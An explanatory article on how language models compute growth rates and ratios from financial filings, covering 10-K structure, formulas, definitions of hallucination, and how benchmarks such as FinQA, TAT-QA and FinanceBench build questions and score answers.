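# Growth rates and other calculations from financial filings: how language models get them wrong and how the errors are counted

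## Annual reports, growth rates and hallucination: the basic terms

Financial question answering means answering questions from a company's published accounts, usually with a number. Analysts and investors have long done this by hand. Many now give the accounts to a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and ask it how fast revenue grew or how wide the profit margin was. The arithmetic rarely goes beyond school level, but models still get it wrong in more than one way. Researchers count the errors with sets of test questions such as FinQA and TAT-QA. They disagree about which errors to call hallucinations, the usual word for a model's unsupported statements.

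### What a filing contains

Most US public companies must file an annual report on Form 10-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator. SEC rules fix the order of topics, and the agency's investor bulletin *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q* goes through them item by item. The early items cover the company's business, risks, properties and lawsuits, and most of the numbers are in Items 7 and 8.

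Item 8 contains the financial statements, which an independent accountant audits. The income statement covers a period, normally a year. It starts with revenue, subtracts each kind of cost in turn and ends with net income, the profit that remains. The balance sheet shows what the company owned and owed on a single date, and assets must equal liabilities plus shareholders' equity. The cash flow statement also covers a period and shows the cash that came in and went out through operations, investments and financing. A fourth statement tracks shareholders' equity. The notes follow the statements, and the SEC's *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007) urges investors to read them because they contain much of the detail on taxes, pensions and stock options. Tables usually state their units near the top, so a reader who misses a line such as "in millions" will read $966 million as $966.

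Item 7 is management's discussion and analysis, in which executives explain in prose why the results changed. A filing may also include profit measures that depart from standard accounting rules, so it can contain two different profit figures for the same year.

An annual report may not state a growth rate. Under Regulation S-K, the SEC's disclosure rules, which Deloitte's *Subpart 229.300 — Financial Information* reproduces, companies "need not recite the amounts of changes from period to period" if readers can readily compute them from the statements. The SEC staff's manual, reproduced in Deloitte's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Position and Results of Operations*, discourages discussion that consists merely of dollar and percentage changes, because the staff want companies to explain the causes. Companies print some calculated figures anyway. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu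 and colleagues (2025) had financial experts examine 1,124 figures from Item 7 of nine companies' filings. The experts could recover 300 from the tables and nearby text, and 88 of those took a calculation, most often a comparison of one item across periods or categories. But companies print the comparisons their managers chose to discuss, and an analyst may ask about any row of any table. Companies leave most ratios to the reader too. The SEC guide presents operating margin and debt-to-equity as calculations for investors to do, whereas most income statements include earnings per share.

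The filing also limits how far back a calculation can go. Its financial statements give detailed figures for the past three years, according to the SEC's older bulletin *How to Read a 10-K*, and smaller companies need to cover only two. Until February 2021, Item 6 also required a five-year summary. Calculating growth over a longer period may now require an older filing.

### The formulas

Take an invented company whose revenue rises from $840 million in one year to $966 million in the next. The increase is $126 million. The percentage change, or growth rate, is that increase divided by the value from which it started:

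(966 − 840) / 840 = 126 / 840 = 0.150 = 15.0%

The divisor, 840, is the base. For a percentage change, the base is normally the earlier value. The choice matters because the same difference in dollars gives a different percentage when the base changes. Revenue that rises from $840 million to $966 million grows by 15.0%, but if it fell from $966 million to $840 million, the change would be −126 / 966, or −13.0%.

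The other measures need more figures for the example company. Its operating income (revenue less the costs of running the business) was $84 million in the earlier year and $116 million in the later one. It has liabilities of $700 million and shareholders' equity of $350 million, and its revenue three years before the latest figure was $600 million.

| Measure | Formula | Invented company |
|---|---|---|
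| Percentage change | (later − earlier) / earlier | (966 − 840) / 840 = 15.0% |
| Ratio, such as debt-to-equity | one quantity / another | 700 / 350 = 2.0 |
| Margin, such as operating margin | profit / revenue | 116 / 966 = 12.0% |
| Change in percentage points | later percentage − earlier percentage | 12.0% − 10.0% = 2.0 points |
| Compound annual growth rate over *n* years | (last / first)^(1/*n*) − 1 | (966 / 600)^(1/3) − 1 = 17.2% |

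A margin is a ratio with revenue as the denominator. Some ratios need more care because they compare a total for the year with a balance on one date. In the SEC guide, inventory turnover is the year's cost of sales divided by the average of the opening and closing inventories.

Changes in a margin are easy to misstate because a margin is already a percentage. The invented company's operating margin rose from 10.0% to 12.0%, an increase of 2.0 percentage points, or 20%, since 2.0 is a fifth of 10.0. Its operating income grew by 38.1%. All three figures are correct, and any of them could answer a loosely worded question about how much "profitability" improved.

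The compound annual growth rate is the constant yearly rate at which the first value would grow into the last. Revenue grew by 61% in total over the three years. Dividing 61 by three gives 20.3%, which is too high because each year's growth builds on the growth before it. Calculating three years of growth requires figures from four years, one more than an income statement normally contains.

### From a question to an answer

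To work out how fast the company's revenue grew, a person or model first has to find the two revenue figures in the right row, for the right years and at the right scale. If either figure comes from the wrong row, the answer will be wrong even if the division is correct. The next steps are to choose the formula, do the calculation, and state the result with the right unit and sign, as an increase of 15.0% rather than a decrease or 15.0 million dollars.

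In *FINQA*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) built a system along these lines. One component retrieves the relevant sentences and table rows. Another writes a short program, which a computer executes. For the invented company, the program would be subtract(966, 840), divide(#0, 840), where #0 is the result of the subtraction. Finance professionals wrote the dataset's questions and the correct programs for them. Division makes up 45% of the operations in those programs and subtraction 28%. Chen and colleagues say division leads because ratios are common in financial analysis.

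A question can be worded so that more than one formula fits. Zhang and colleagues point out that a sentence beginning "the company's revenue increased by" may be correctly completed with either a percentage or a dollar amount, so they tell the model which kind of value to supply. For the invented company, "by how much did revenue grow?" can be answered with 15.0% or $126 million, and a grader who expects one may mark the other wrong.

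A language model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a short run of digits. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the input and everything it has written so far (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*). One token is selected, and the process repeats. Some systems also let the model call a calculator or run a program. Without such a tool, the model produces the digits of "15.0%" the same way it produces the words around them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cautions against attributing too much to this process, since human speakers also produce one word at a time. It traces errors to the statistics of training and to tests that reward guessing. A calculator prevents slips in the division, but the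 model can still give it the wrong numbers.

### Correctness and faithfulness

An answer is correct if it matches the gold answer, the one that a benchmark treats as right. It is faithful if the document supplied supports it. (Some researchers call faithfulness "adherence" or "groundedness".) An answer of 15.0% passes both tests, even if that figure doesn't appear in the filing. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied machine-written summaries of BBC news articles and did not count anything a reader can infer from the document as hallucination.

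An answer can be correct without being faithful to its source. If a user supplies a page that contains the $966 million but not the $840 million, and the model answers 15.0% anyway, the answer is correct but nothing on the page supports it. In an example from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, the user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. *HalluLens* classes this answer as a hallucination even though it is true. If a filing contains a misprint, a faithful answer will repeat it and be wrong.

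Researchers divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic, but they define the terms differently. For Maynez and colleagues, an intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the document. For example, one summary called Sadiq Khan a former mayor when the article described him as a candidate for mayor of London. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that cannot be inferred from the document. One summary correctly gave the year of the election as 2016, but the year was not in the article. Bang and colleagues instead define an intrinsic hallucination as one that is inconsistent with the input, and an extrinsic hallucination as one that is inconsistent with the model's training data.

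The change in definition affects how errors in financial answers are classified. An invented growth rate would be extrinsic under the 2020 definition. Agnimo and colleagues, who follow the 2025 definition, would call it intrinsic because the information supplied does not support it. FAITH applies the later usage to finance and defines an intrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the context provided. This sense is more useful when the question comes with a filing and what the model may have learned about the company in training is irrelevant.

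### An answer of 13%

Now suppose the model answers that the invented company's revenue grew by 13%. It could get this figure by dividing the increase by the later year's revenue instead of the earlier year's: 126 / 966 = 13.0%. Both revenue figures, the subtraction and the division are correct. The answer is clearly wrong, but it is much less certain whether it is a hallucination.

The wrong growth rate is arguably an intrinsic hallucination. The filing implies 15.0%, and 13% conflicts with it. The 2020 definition seems to fit well, since the model has taken material from the document and misrepresented it. Kalai and colleagues give a model's failure to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as an example of an intrinsic hallucination. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. That error also misrepresents material the model was given, without adding anything from outside.

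On the other hand, the model has made up no facts about the company's accounts. *LAVA* (2026), a framework for auditing financial documents, ties factual hallucination to evidence absent from the source and counts purely numerical errors in a separate rate. But it also counts hallucinated formulas as hallucinations, so a wrong base might be counted as either. The error list in *FinSAgent* (2026), a system for answering questions about SEC filings, also separates rounding and scale errors from hallucination. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark built on such filings, counts as hallucinations fabricated percentages that contradict the evidence or are absent from it. The 13% contradicts the evidence, but "fabricated" does not describe it well, because it comes from dividing one audited figure by another.

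Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that disputes of this kind come from leaving the standard of truth unstated. They count an output as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false relative to a chosen reference. In one of their examples, a summary of a news article about quarterly earnings, the reference is the set of facts stated in the article. If that reference is applied strictly to the invented company, both 13% and the correct 15.0% are "unknown" rather than false, because the revenues are stated but the growth rate is not. If the reference also includes arithmetic and the definition of growth, 13% is false. Liu and colleagues also separate hallucination from planning errors, in which a model has the facts right but acts on them badly. A model that writes out both revenues correctly and then picks the wrong divisor seems to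 make an error of this kind, but its statement that revenue grew by 13% is still a false claim about the company.

Checking an answer is difficult for the same reason. Someone who searches the filing for "13%" will not find it, but may not find "15.0%" either. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) therefore treats calculated figures as a separate kind of claim. The system works out which formula the answer implies, fetches the inputs from the table and recalculates, because ordinary text comparison fails on ratios and margins even when the right passage has been found.

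Recalculation shows that 13% is wrong, but not how the model arrived at it. The model may have divided by 966. It would also have answered 13.0% if it had misread the later revenue as $949 million and used the correct formula, and it might have given the same answer without doing any calculation. If the response gives only the percentage, a reader cannot tell which of these happened.

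## What FinQA, TAT-QA and their successors ask

Because a percentage alone doesn't show how it was calculated, Chen and colleagues stored a complete calculation with each answer in FinQA and asked models to supply the calculation too. TAT-QA, from the same year, also records calculations, but it treats units separately and includes questions that only require reading. Several later datasets reuse questions from one or both and make the figures harder to find.

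### Building FinQA

Chen and colleagues built FinQA from FinTabNet, an existing collection of earnings reports that S&P 500 companies published between 1999 and 2019. They used single pages instead of whole reports, and kept only pages with at most one table. They also discarded tables with more than 20 rows, more than two header rows or a nested layout, along with lists such as catalogs. That left 12,719 pages. A full balance sheet often has more than 20 rows, so the filters probably removed many of the main financial statements and favored small tables from elsewhere in the reports. The average table in FinQA has just over six rows.

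Eleven US-based finance professionals, including accountants and MBAs, then wrote the questions over about eight weeks, earning around $2 a question. Cheaper crowd workers had been the usual choice for datasets of this kind, but in a trial many of them could not do the task. For each page, the professionals had to write a question that was "meaningful for financial analysis", set out the calculation in at most five steps, and mark the sentences and table rows it relied on. They could skip a page if they saw no worthwhile question to ask about it.

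FinQA contains 8,281 questions on 2,789 pages, or about three per page. The text and table on a page together average fewer than 700 tokens. Later papers sometimes call these pages reports, which makes FinQA look broader than it is. *Enhancing Financial Question Answering* (2026) does this in a comparison of datasets.

The question writers were encouraged to combine text and table, but only 14.15% of the questions need both. The table alone is enough for 62.43% and the text alone for 23.42%. Almost half (46.30%) depend on a single sentence or table row. Growth-rate questions can easily be among these, because a table normally puts this year's revenue and last year's in the same row.

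### The operation language

FinQA programs use ten operations. Six take numbers: add, subtract, multiply, divide, exp (which raises one number to the power of another) and greater (which compares two numbers and returns yes or no). The other four take the name of a table row and return its sum, average, maximum or minimum. A number can come from the page, from an earlier step (#0 for the first, #1 for the second) or from a list of constants.

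In the growth-rate program for the invented company, the base is the last number:

subtract(966, 840), divide(#0, 840)

If a model writes 966 there instead of 840, the program still runs and returns 0.130, the mistaken 13% discussed earlier. A compound annual growth rate takes more work. Revenue rose from $600 million to $966 million over three years, so the program is:

divide(966, 600), divide(const_1, const_3), exp(#0, #1), subtract(#2, const_1)

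The calculation returns 0.172, or 17.2% a year. The 1 and the 3 are constants because neither has to appear on the page. A model has to supply the cube root that three years of growth require.

FinQA programs also use constants to convert units. If one figure is $1.5 billion and another is $50 million, the program has to multiply 1.5 by 1,000 before adding 50. FinQA therefore tests unit conversion as a step in the calculation, and a model that skips it will get the wrong total even if it copies both figures correctly.

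Division and subtraction account for almost three quarters of the operations in the dataset, addition for 14.98%, multiplication for 5.82% and six other operations for the remaining 5.7%. Of the programs, 59.10% have one step, 32.71% have two and 8.19% have three or more. Growth rates mostly take two steps, since a percentage change normally requires a subtraction and a division. One-step divisions are more likely to calculate shares or ratios, such as one cost as a fraction of total costs.

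### The original system and its scores

Chen and colleagues used their system, FinQANet, to show how hard the task was in 2021. Their language models could not process a full page of up to 2,679 tokens at once, so a retriever first selected the most relevant sentences. It turned each table row into a sentence, such as "the risk-free interest rate of 2006 is 5%", then paired every sentence on the page with the question and used BERT, a small language model, to score its relevance. The three highest-scoring sentences, which included 89.66% of the facts that the question writers had marked, went to the second component, the generator.

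The generator wrote the program one token at a time. It could pick a number or row name from the question and the retrieved sentences, an operation or constant from the fixed list, or the result of an earlier step. A filter blocked any choice that would break the language's grammar. A computer then ran the program, so FinQANet did no arithmetic itself.

The best version's final value matched the gold answer on 61.24% of the test questions (execution accuracy), and its program was mathematically equivalent to the gold one on 58.86% (program accuracy). The paper's introduction gives the execution accuracy as 65.05%, but the results table and the breakdowns use 61.24%. Two finance professionals who had not written the questions averaged 91.16% on a sample of 200, and crowd workers averaged 50.68%.

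| Test questions | FinQANet's execution accuracy |
|---|---|
| One-step program | 67.61% |
| Two-step program | 59.08% |
| Three or more steps | 22.78% |
| Table only | 67.38% |
| Text only | 54.86% |
| Table and text together | 43.80% |
| Program contains a constant | 43.88% |

FinQANet's accuracy was about nine points lower on two-step questions than on one-step questions, and it fell much further when a third step was needed. The three-step result probably rests on fewer than 100 test questions, so its exact value means little, but the drop is too large to be chance. Questions that combined table and text were also hard. When the researchers gave the generator the correct supporting facts, its accuracy rose to 70.00%, so retrieval accounted for only part of the gap between FinQANet and the experts.

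Models at the time did far better when they wrote a program. A version that tried to produce the final number directly got 0.30% of questions right. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, because they come from small models trained on 6,251 FinQA questions, and current models can read the whole page and often calculate without a program.

### TAT-QA: reading, calculating and choosing the scale

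Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *TAT-QA*, built a larger dataset with a different mix of questions. They downloaded about 500 recent financial reports and used software to find the tables, keeping those with 3 to 30 rows and 3 to 6 columns. Annotators then kept a table only if at least two nearby paragraphs described or added to it. The annotators were about 30 university students of finance or similar subjects who had scored at least 95% on a test. Two other people checked each piece of work. After three months the dataset had 16,552 questions on 2,757 combinations of table and text, from 182 reports.

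Each combination has at least six questions. Zhu and colleagues wanted questions that would be useful in financial analysis, but they also encouraged the annotators to write ones that people without much financial knowledge could answer. The answers have four types:

| Answer type | Questions | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Span | 7,139 | copy one figure or phrase |
| Spans | 2,072 | copy several |
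| Counting | 377 | count the items that meet a condition |
| Arithmetic | 6,964 | calculate a number |

Only 42% of TAT-QA questions require arithmetic, whereas FinQA's writers had to make every question require a calculation, so an overall TAT-QA score partly measures how well a model finds and copies text. Percentage changes account for 10.2% of the test questions, which is still about 170. Questions that draw on both the table and the paragraphs make up 32% of TAT-QA, a larger share than in FinQA.

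Every calculated answer comes with a derivation, an ordinary arithmetic expression that serves the same purpose as a FinQA program. In one example, a table shows gaming revenue rising from $10,353 million in 2018 to $11,386 million in 2019. The derivation of the percentage change is (11,386 − 10,353) / 10,353, and the answer is 9.98%. For counting questions, the derivation is a list of the items to count.

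TAT-QA's main novelty is its treatment of scale, which a table cell such as "110,360" leaves out. It stores the number and its scale (none, thousand, million, billion or percent) as separate parts of the answer. In the same revenue table, 2018 revenue excluding devices is 110,360 − 5,134 = 105,226, and the answer is complete only when the model adds "million". For the invented company, the answer about revenue growth would be either 126 with the scale "million" or 15.0 with the scale "percent".

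The scale of the answer can differ from the scale of the inputs. Another question is what share of total revenue came from the commercial cloud business. The cloud revenue, $38.1 billion, is in the text, while the total, $125,843 million, is in the table. A model has to convert one figure to the other's unit before dividing to get 30.28%, and the scale of that answer is "percent".

Zhu and colleagues also built a system, TagOp, which tagged the relevant cells and words and then chose one of ten operators. One of these, "change ratio", calculated percentage change, so TagOp had the formula built in, unlike FinQANet. It still had to find the two figures and put them in the right order, because the order determines which figure is the base. A separate component predicted the scale. Adding the change-ratio operator to the other nine raised the share of exactly right answers on the test set from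 45.1% to 50.1%.

That 50.1% is an exact-match score. TagOp scored 58.0 on the second metric, F1, which gives partial credit when a copied phrase overlaps with the correct one. On a sample of 301 questions, human annotators scored 84.1% on exact match and 90.8 on F1. F1 gives no partial credit for numbers, which must have the right sign and scale, so TagOp scored 42.5 on both metrics for arithmetic questions. For anyone interested in growth rates, that score is more useful than the overall 58.0.

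### From single questions to conversations

*ConvFinQA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) turned FinQA's calculations into conversations by splitting each program into steps and making each step a turn. It also added turns that simply ask for a number. These turns formed an outline for which finance professionals wrote natural questions. They could skip turns or reject an outline that made no sense. The dataset has 3,892 conversations with 14,115 questions, and 1,177 of the conversations join two FinQA questions about the same page.

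In such a conversation about the invented company, the questioner might ask for the latest revenue, then the previous year's, then the change between them, and then that change as a percentage of the earlier figure. The last question specifies the base, which the model would have to infer from a standalone question about "growth", but the model has to work out what "that change" refers to. In a sample of 200 questions, more than 60% depended on earlier ones.

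FinQANet scored 68.90% on ConvFinQA, compared with 89.44% for experts. This was higher than its FinQA score, but about a third of the ConvFinQA questions only require finding a number on the page, and it scored 82.54% on those. On questions that needed a calculation, it scored 62.14%, close to its FinQA result. Once it got one turn wrong, it rarely got the following turns right. GPT-3 scored below 50% even when given the correct supporting facts, and was worse at picking out a number than at calculating. When asked for "that value in the subsequent year", it often repeated the previous year's value.

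### From a page to a whole filing

FinQA and ConvFinQA both give the model the page it needs. *DocFinQA* (Reddy, Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues, 2024) traced FinQA's pages back to their original filings and supplied each filing in full, which raised the average length from under 700 words to about 123,000. It matched 7,437 of FinQA's questions to filings, and these questions came from only 801 documents.

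Most of the other questions dropped out because the researchers could not obtain the filing or the file conversion failed. Some dropped out later, when a language model rewrote the FinQA programs as Python code with readable variable names. Reddy and colleagues compared the wording of the questions before and after and found no major group missing, although questions beginning "what decrease" and "what percentual", which could be about percentage changes, made up a significantly smaller share afterward.

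Longer documents made the task slow for people too. Three professionals with four to five years' experience of financial documents tried 200 questions on the longest filings, using a search function and a calculator. They averaged 25 minutes per question and got 41% right. GPT-4 got 47.5% right when a search system picked out passages for it, and at most 23% when it worked through the filing in sections.

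Some of those errors may come from the way the questions are written. The FinQA question writers were working from a single page, so they did not need to specify the company or table. One DocFinQA question, about a filing by the food company Kellogg, is "What was the average cash flow from 2004 to 2006?" The gold answer is 892.3, the average of three figures from one row. But a complete filing contains several cash flow figures for each year, so a careful reader could choose a different row and average it correctly.

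### Naming the company and finding the page

The problem becomes worse when a system has to search many companies' documents. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems search a collection and pass what they find to a language model. A question used to test them has to include enough detail to identify the page it is about. For *T²-RAGBench*, Strich, Isgorur and colleagues (2025) had four financial experts check samples from three existing datasets. Only 11.8% of the original questions had a single correct answer without the page. For example, the FinQA question "What was the net change in tax positions in 2014?" could be answered from almost any company's accounts.

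Strich and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3.3-70B, reword the questions to include details such as the company's name and the report's year, but kept the original answers. After the rewording, more than 90% of the sampled questions had one correct answer. The full set has 23,088 questions: all of FinQA, the opening questions of ConvFinQA's conversations, and the numerical questions from TAT-DQA, a dataset closely related to TAT-QA.

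When the researchers examined wrong answers by models that had the right page, they attributed about 6% to faulty rewording of the question. Nearly 90% of those rewordings confused values with percentages, for example by asking for a percentage when the original question asked for a value. A model that answered the reworded question correctly would be marked wrong because its response was compared with the answer to the original question.

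### Open questions about filings

Islam, Kannappan and colleagues wrote new questions for *FinanceBench* (2023) instead of adapting old ones. They thought existing datasets were too far from the daily work of analysts, who have to find information before they can reason about it. FinanceBench has 10,231 questions about 40 US-listed companies. Three quarters of its documents are 10-Ks, and the rest include quarterly reports and earnings releases.

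Annotators asked a standard list of 25 questions about most of the companies, such as whether operating margins had been consistent over time. They also wrote 1,323 questions specific to one company's filing. For the remaining 7,983, annotators extracted up to 18 basic figures per filing, and software used templates to turn these into questions about ratios and other calculated measures. One of these asks for PepsiCo's depreciation and amortization as a percentage of revenue, which requires figures from two financial statements.

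Models answer in their own words, and in the original study people judged the answers. They accepted small rounding differences and a change of unit from millions to billions, and they counted wrong answers separately from refusals to answer. In the study's best-known result, GPT-4-Turbo with a search system failed on 81% of the 150 test questions, but it declined to answer 101 of them and got only 20 wrong. Llama 2 with the same search system also answered 19% correctly, but it gave 104 wrong answers and declined 17 times, which would make it far more dangerous for an analyst to use.

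Most researchers use only those 150 questions, which Patronus AI's *FinanceBench* page offers free for noncommercial use, with the full set under license. Templates produced 78% of the full set but only a third of the sample, which takes 50 questions from each process. *Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning* (2024) sorted the 141 questions whose documents were still available and found that 53 ask for a single figure and 47 for a complex calculation. A model could therefore do fairly well on the public sample by looking things up.

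The original results for these datasets give a rough idea of how much harder the questions become when a system has to find the figures:

| Dataset and model | With the relevant passage | When the system searches for it |
|---|---|---|
| FinQA, FinQANet | 70.0% | 61.2%, within one page |
| DocFinQA, GPT-3.5 | 67.5% | 40.7%, within one filing |
| T²-RAGBench, Llama 3.3-70B | 72.7% | 40.9%, among roughly 2,000 to 3,000 pages |
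| FinanceBench, GPT-4-Turbo | 85% | 50% within one filing, 19% among all filings |

The scoring rules differ between rows, so scores can be compared only within a row. The DocFinQA row uses that dataset's development questions. The prompt can also include the filing itself, cut short where necessary, instead of search results. On FinanceBench, GPT-4-Turbo scored 79% this way when the question came after the filing and 25% when it came before.

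### What the questions leave out

Before calculating a company's growth rate, an analyst has to decide which measure is worth comparing, over which period, and whether a one-off event has distorted either year. In all these datasets, the question writer has already made most of those choices. FinanceBench tests judgment the most, for example by asking whether a company is capital-intensive. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that some of its gold answers are contestable because the right answer can depend on the analyst's assumptions.

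Analysts also compare companies and follow trends through several years' filings. Each FinQA question draws on a single page. Each of FinanceBench's 150 public questions concerns a single document, though these documents average 143 pages, according to *AgenticRAG* (2026). Islam and colleagues left comparisons between companies out of FinanceBench, partly because the analysts they interviewed said they mostly asked about one company at a time. FinanceBench also excludes private documents and follow-up questions. ConvFinQA includes follow-up questions, but they come from a prepared outline, so the user never challenges a doubtful answer or changes direction in response to one.

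Newer benchmarks fill some of these gaps. Experts from banks, hedge funds and startups wrote the 537 questions in *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025) and were instructed to make them require several documents. They focused on documents from 2024 onwards, which most models had not seen in training. DocMath-Eval, which *Synthetic Data-Driven Prompt Tuning for Financial QA over Tables and Documents* (2025) uses, combines reworked FinQA and TAT-QA questions with questions on long documents with several tables. *FinMMDocR* (2025) adds charts and realistic scenarios such as financial forecasting. FinanceQA, also from 2025, imitates the work of analysts at financial institutions, and models failed about 60% of its tasks, according to *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026).

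For growth rates, the most important omission from these datasets is questions that have no answer. Every question in FinQA and TAT-QA was written to be answerable from a given page, so every question has a gold answer. FinQA has no question, for example, that asks for growth since 2015 when the page begins in 2017. A model therefore loses no marks on FinQA for always producing a number, and can only lose marks by saying that the page lacks the necessary figure. FinanceBench has a few exceptions, because some of its 25 standard questions make no sense for some companies. When the question is about a financial services company's gross margin, for instance, the annotators' answer explains that there is little point in using that measure for such a company.

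## How answers are scored and how reliable the answer keys are

Researchers score a model on FinQA and TAT-QA by comparing its answers with the gold answer supplied for each question. They have to decide whether 0.15 matches 15%, whether 15.5% is close enough to 15.0%, and whether to accept a right number from a doubtful calculation. These decisions can change a score by tens of points, and some of the gold answers are also wrong.

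### Comparing values and comparing programs

Chen and colleagues score FinQA in two ways. One is execution accuracy, which compares the result of running the model's program with the gold answer. For the invented company's growth rate, any program that returns 0.15 counts as right.

Program accuracy compares the calculations instead. The scoring software replaces the numbers in both programs with symbols, then tests whether the two expressions are mathematically equivalent. With a for 966 and b for 840, the gold program for the growth rate becomes (a − b) / b. A program that divides by 966 instead of 840 becomes (a − b) / a and is marked wrong. Adding two numbers in a different order from the gold program is not counted as an error, because a + b equals b + a.

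Chen and colleagues point out that execution accuracy tends to be too high because a model can reach the right value by chance. This is easiest on yes/no questions, where a guess is right half the time. FinQA has about 150 of those, according to Strich and colleagues. A model can also take a figure from the wrong row and still get the right answer if both rows contain the same number.

Program accuracy tends to be too low, because some questions have more than one correct program. Suppose a page gives the invented company's total revenue of $966 million and the revenue of its two divisions, $500 million and $466 million. A model that adds the divisions gets the right total, but its program won't match a gold program that uses the printed total. A common shortcut for growth rates, dividing the later value by the earlier one and subtracting 1, may also be marked wrong, even though it gives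 the same result as the usual formula (966 / 840 − 1 equals (966 − 840) / 840). Chen and colleagues describe replacing all the arguments with symbols. If that includes the constant 1, the shortcut becomes a / b − c, which is not equivalent to (a − b) / b.

The best version of FinQANet scored 2.4 points lower on program accuracy than on execution accuracy, or about 27 test questions. The scores don't show how many of those answers were right by luck and how many came from valid alternative programs. The two finance professionals had a larger gap, averaging 91.16% on execution accuracy and 87.49% on program accuracy. They also agreed with each other less often on programs (86.76%) than on values (92.65%). Professionals who write out their calculations are unlikely to get the right value by luck that often, so most of their gap probably comes from valid alternatives.

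Models that reason in prose produce no FinQA program to compare, so many recent studies check only the final value.

### The non-vested shares

Chen and colleagues illustrate FinQANet's weaknesses with three errors, and in one of them the model's answer is numerically right. The question asks for the percentage change in the total fair value of a company's non-vested shares, which are shares granted to employees who have not yet met the conditions for keeping them. The table gives the number of shares and their average value:

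| | Shares | Value per share |
|---|---|---|
| May 31, 2009 | 762 | 42 |
| May 31, 2010 | 713 | 42 |

The total value is the number of shares times the value per share, so the gold program multiplies first:

multiply(762, 42), multiply(713, 42), subtract(#1, #0), divide(#2, #0)

The totals are 32,004 for 2009 and 29,946 for 2010. The difference is −2,058, and −2,058 / 32,004 is −0.0643, or −6.4%. FinQANet's program leaves out the value per share:

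subtract(713, 762), divide(#0, 762)

This is −49 / 762, which is also −6.4%. The two results are exactly equal because the 42 cancels.

FinQANet's program therefore passes on execution accuracy, even though the paper lists it as an error. Whether it passes on program accuracy depends on whether the two 42s get the same symbol, which Chen and colleagues don't specify. If both are v, the gold program is (bv − av) / av, which simplifies to FinQANet's program, (b − a) / a, and FinQANet's program passes. If the 2010 value gets its own symbol, w, the gold program is (bw − av) / av, which doesn't simplify, and FinQANet's program fails. Separate symbols seem better here, since the two 42s are values from different years that happen to be equal.

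Suppose the value per share had risen to 45 in 2010. The total would have been 713 × 45 = 32,085, an increase of 0.25%. FinQANet's program would still return −6.4%, which is wrong in both sign and size, because it calculates the change in the number of shares. That equals the change in total value only when the value per share stays the same.

### Percent or decimal

Most FinQA growth rates have two gold answers. One is the question writer's written answer, usually a percentage. The other is the result of running the gold program, usually a decimal, which a description of the data on GitHub calls "the gold execution result". The written answer is less dependable, and in a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face it is sometimes blank. Strich and colleagues found that some written answers did not match their formulas, so they recalculated the answers from the formulas.

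Language models usually answer with a percentage, such as "15%", while the executed gold answer is a decimal, such as 0.15. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) graded three small models on about 6,100 FinQA questions each. An answer counted as right if it came within 2% of the gold answer, either as given or after multiplication by 100, 0.01, 1,000 or 0.001. Between 58% and 61% of the answers graded as right matched only after rescaling. Without rescaling, the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, the best of the three, would have fallen from 69.9% to below 30%.

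Rescaling can also count wrong answers as correct. Under the rule, an answer of 150 matches a gold answer of 0.15, because 150 × 0.001 = 0.15. Wang checked the rescaled matches and found that 96–98% of those on FinQA were on questions that asked for a percentage or ratio, where 15 and 0.15 mean the same thing. The doubtful matches made up 0.9–1.4% of all FinQA answers and 2.9–5.1% of TAT-QA answers.

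TAT-QA has less of this ambiguity because answers to percentage questions must include the scale "percent", as *Error-Driven Prompt Optimization for Arithmetic Reasoning* (2025) explains.

### Signs and tolerance

A fall in revenue from $966 million to $840 million is a change of −13.0%, but "revenue decreased by 13.0%" is also correct. Wang always treats a wrong sign as an error. *FinanceReasoning* (Tang, E and colleagues, 2025) reports that FinanceMath, another set of financial calculation questions, ignores signs. In an example from *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025), the model calculated a signed difference where the gold answer gave only the size of the change. The paper counts this as a logical error by the model, although the question's wording may be as much the cause.

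The permitted distance from the gold answer also varies, by a factor of ten. Wang allows 2%. BizBench, a collection of business and finance tests that includes questions from FinQA and TAT-QA, allows 1%. Tang and colleagues, who revised those questions, allow 0.2%. These tolerances are percentages of the answer itself, so for a growth rate of 15.0% they are narrow:

| Tolerance | Accepted range for a gold answer of 15.0% |
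|---|---|
| 2% | 14.70% to 15.30% |
| 1% | 14.85% to 15.15% |
| 0.2% | 14.97% to 15.03% |

The mistaken 13% fails in every row, so the choice mainly affects rounded answers. In TAT-QA's gaming example, revenue grew by 9.98%. An answer of "10%" passes with a 1% tolerance and narrowly fails with a 0.2% tolerance. Tang and colleagues can be this strict because their questions specify the number of decimal places. Other researchers allow for small rounding differences. In *Improved LLM Agents for Financial Document Question Answering* (2025), for instance, both 0.98 and 0.979 count as right when the gold answer is 0.98.

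A percentage tolerance is strictest when growth is slow. If revenue grew by 1.24% and the model answers 1.2%, the answer is 3% too low and fails at all three levels, though few analysts would object to it. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) accepts any answer within 1% or one unit of the gold answer. If one unit means one percentage point, this rule accepts 1.2% but is too lenient, because it would also accept 2%.

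### Rounded inputs

A model can also get a wrong answer by using the right formula on figures that somebody has already rounded. Rounded to the nearest $0.1 billion, the invented company's revenue rises from $0.8 billion to $1.0 billion, which gives growth of 25% instead of the correct 15%. Rounding changes each revenue figure by no more than 5%, but it makes the growth rate two thirds too high.

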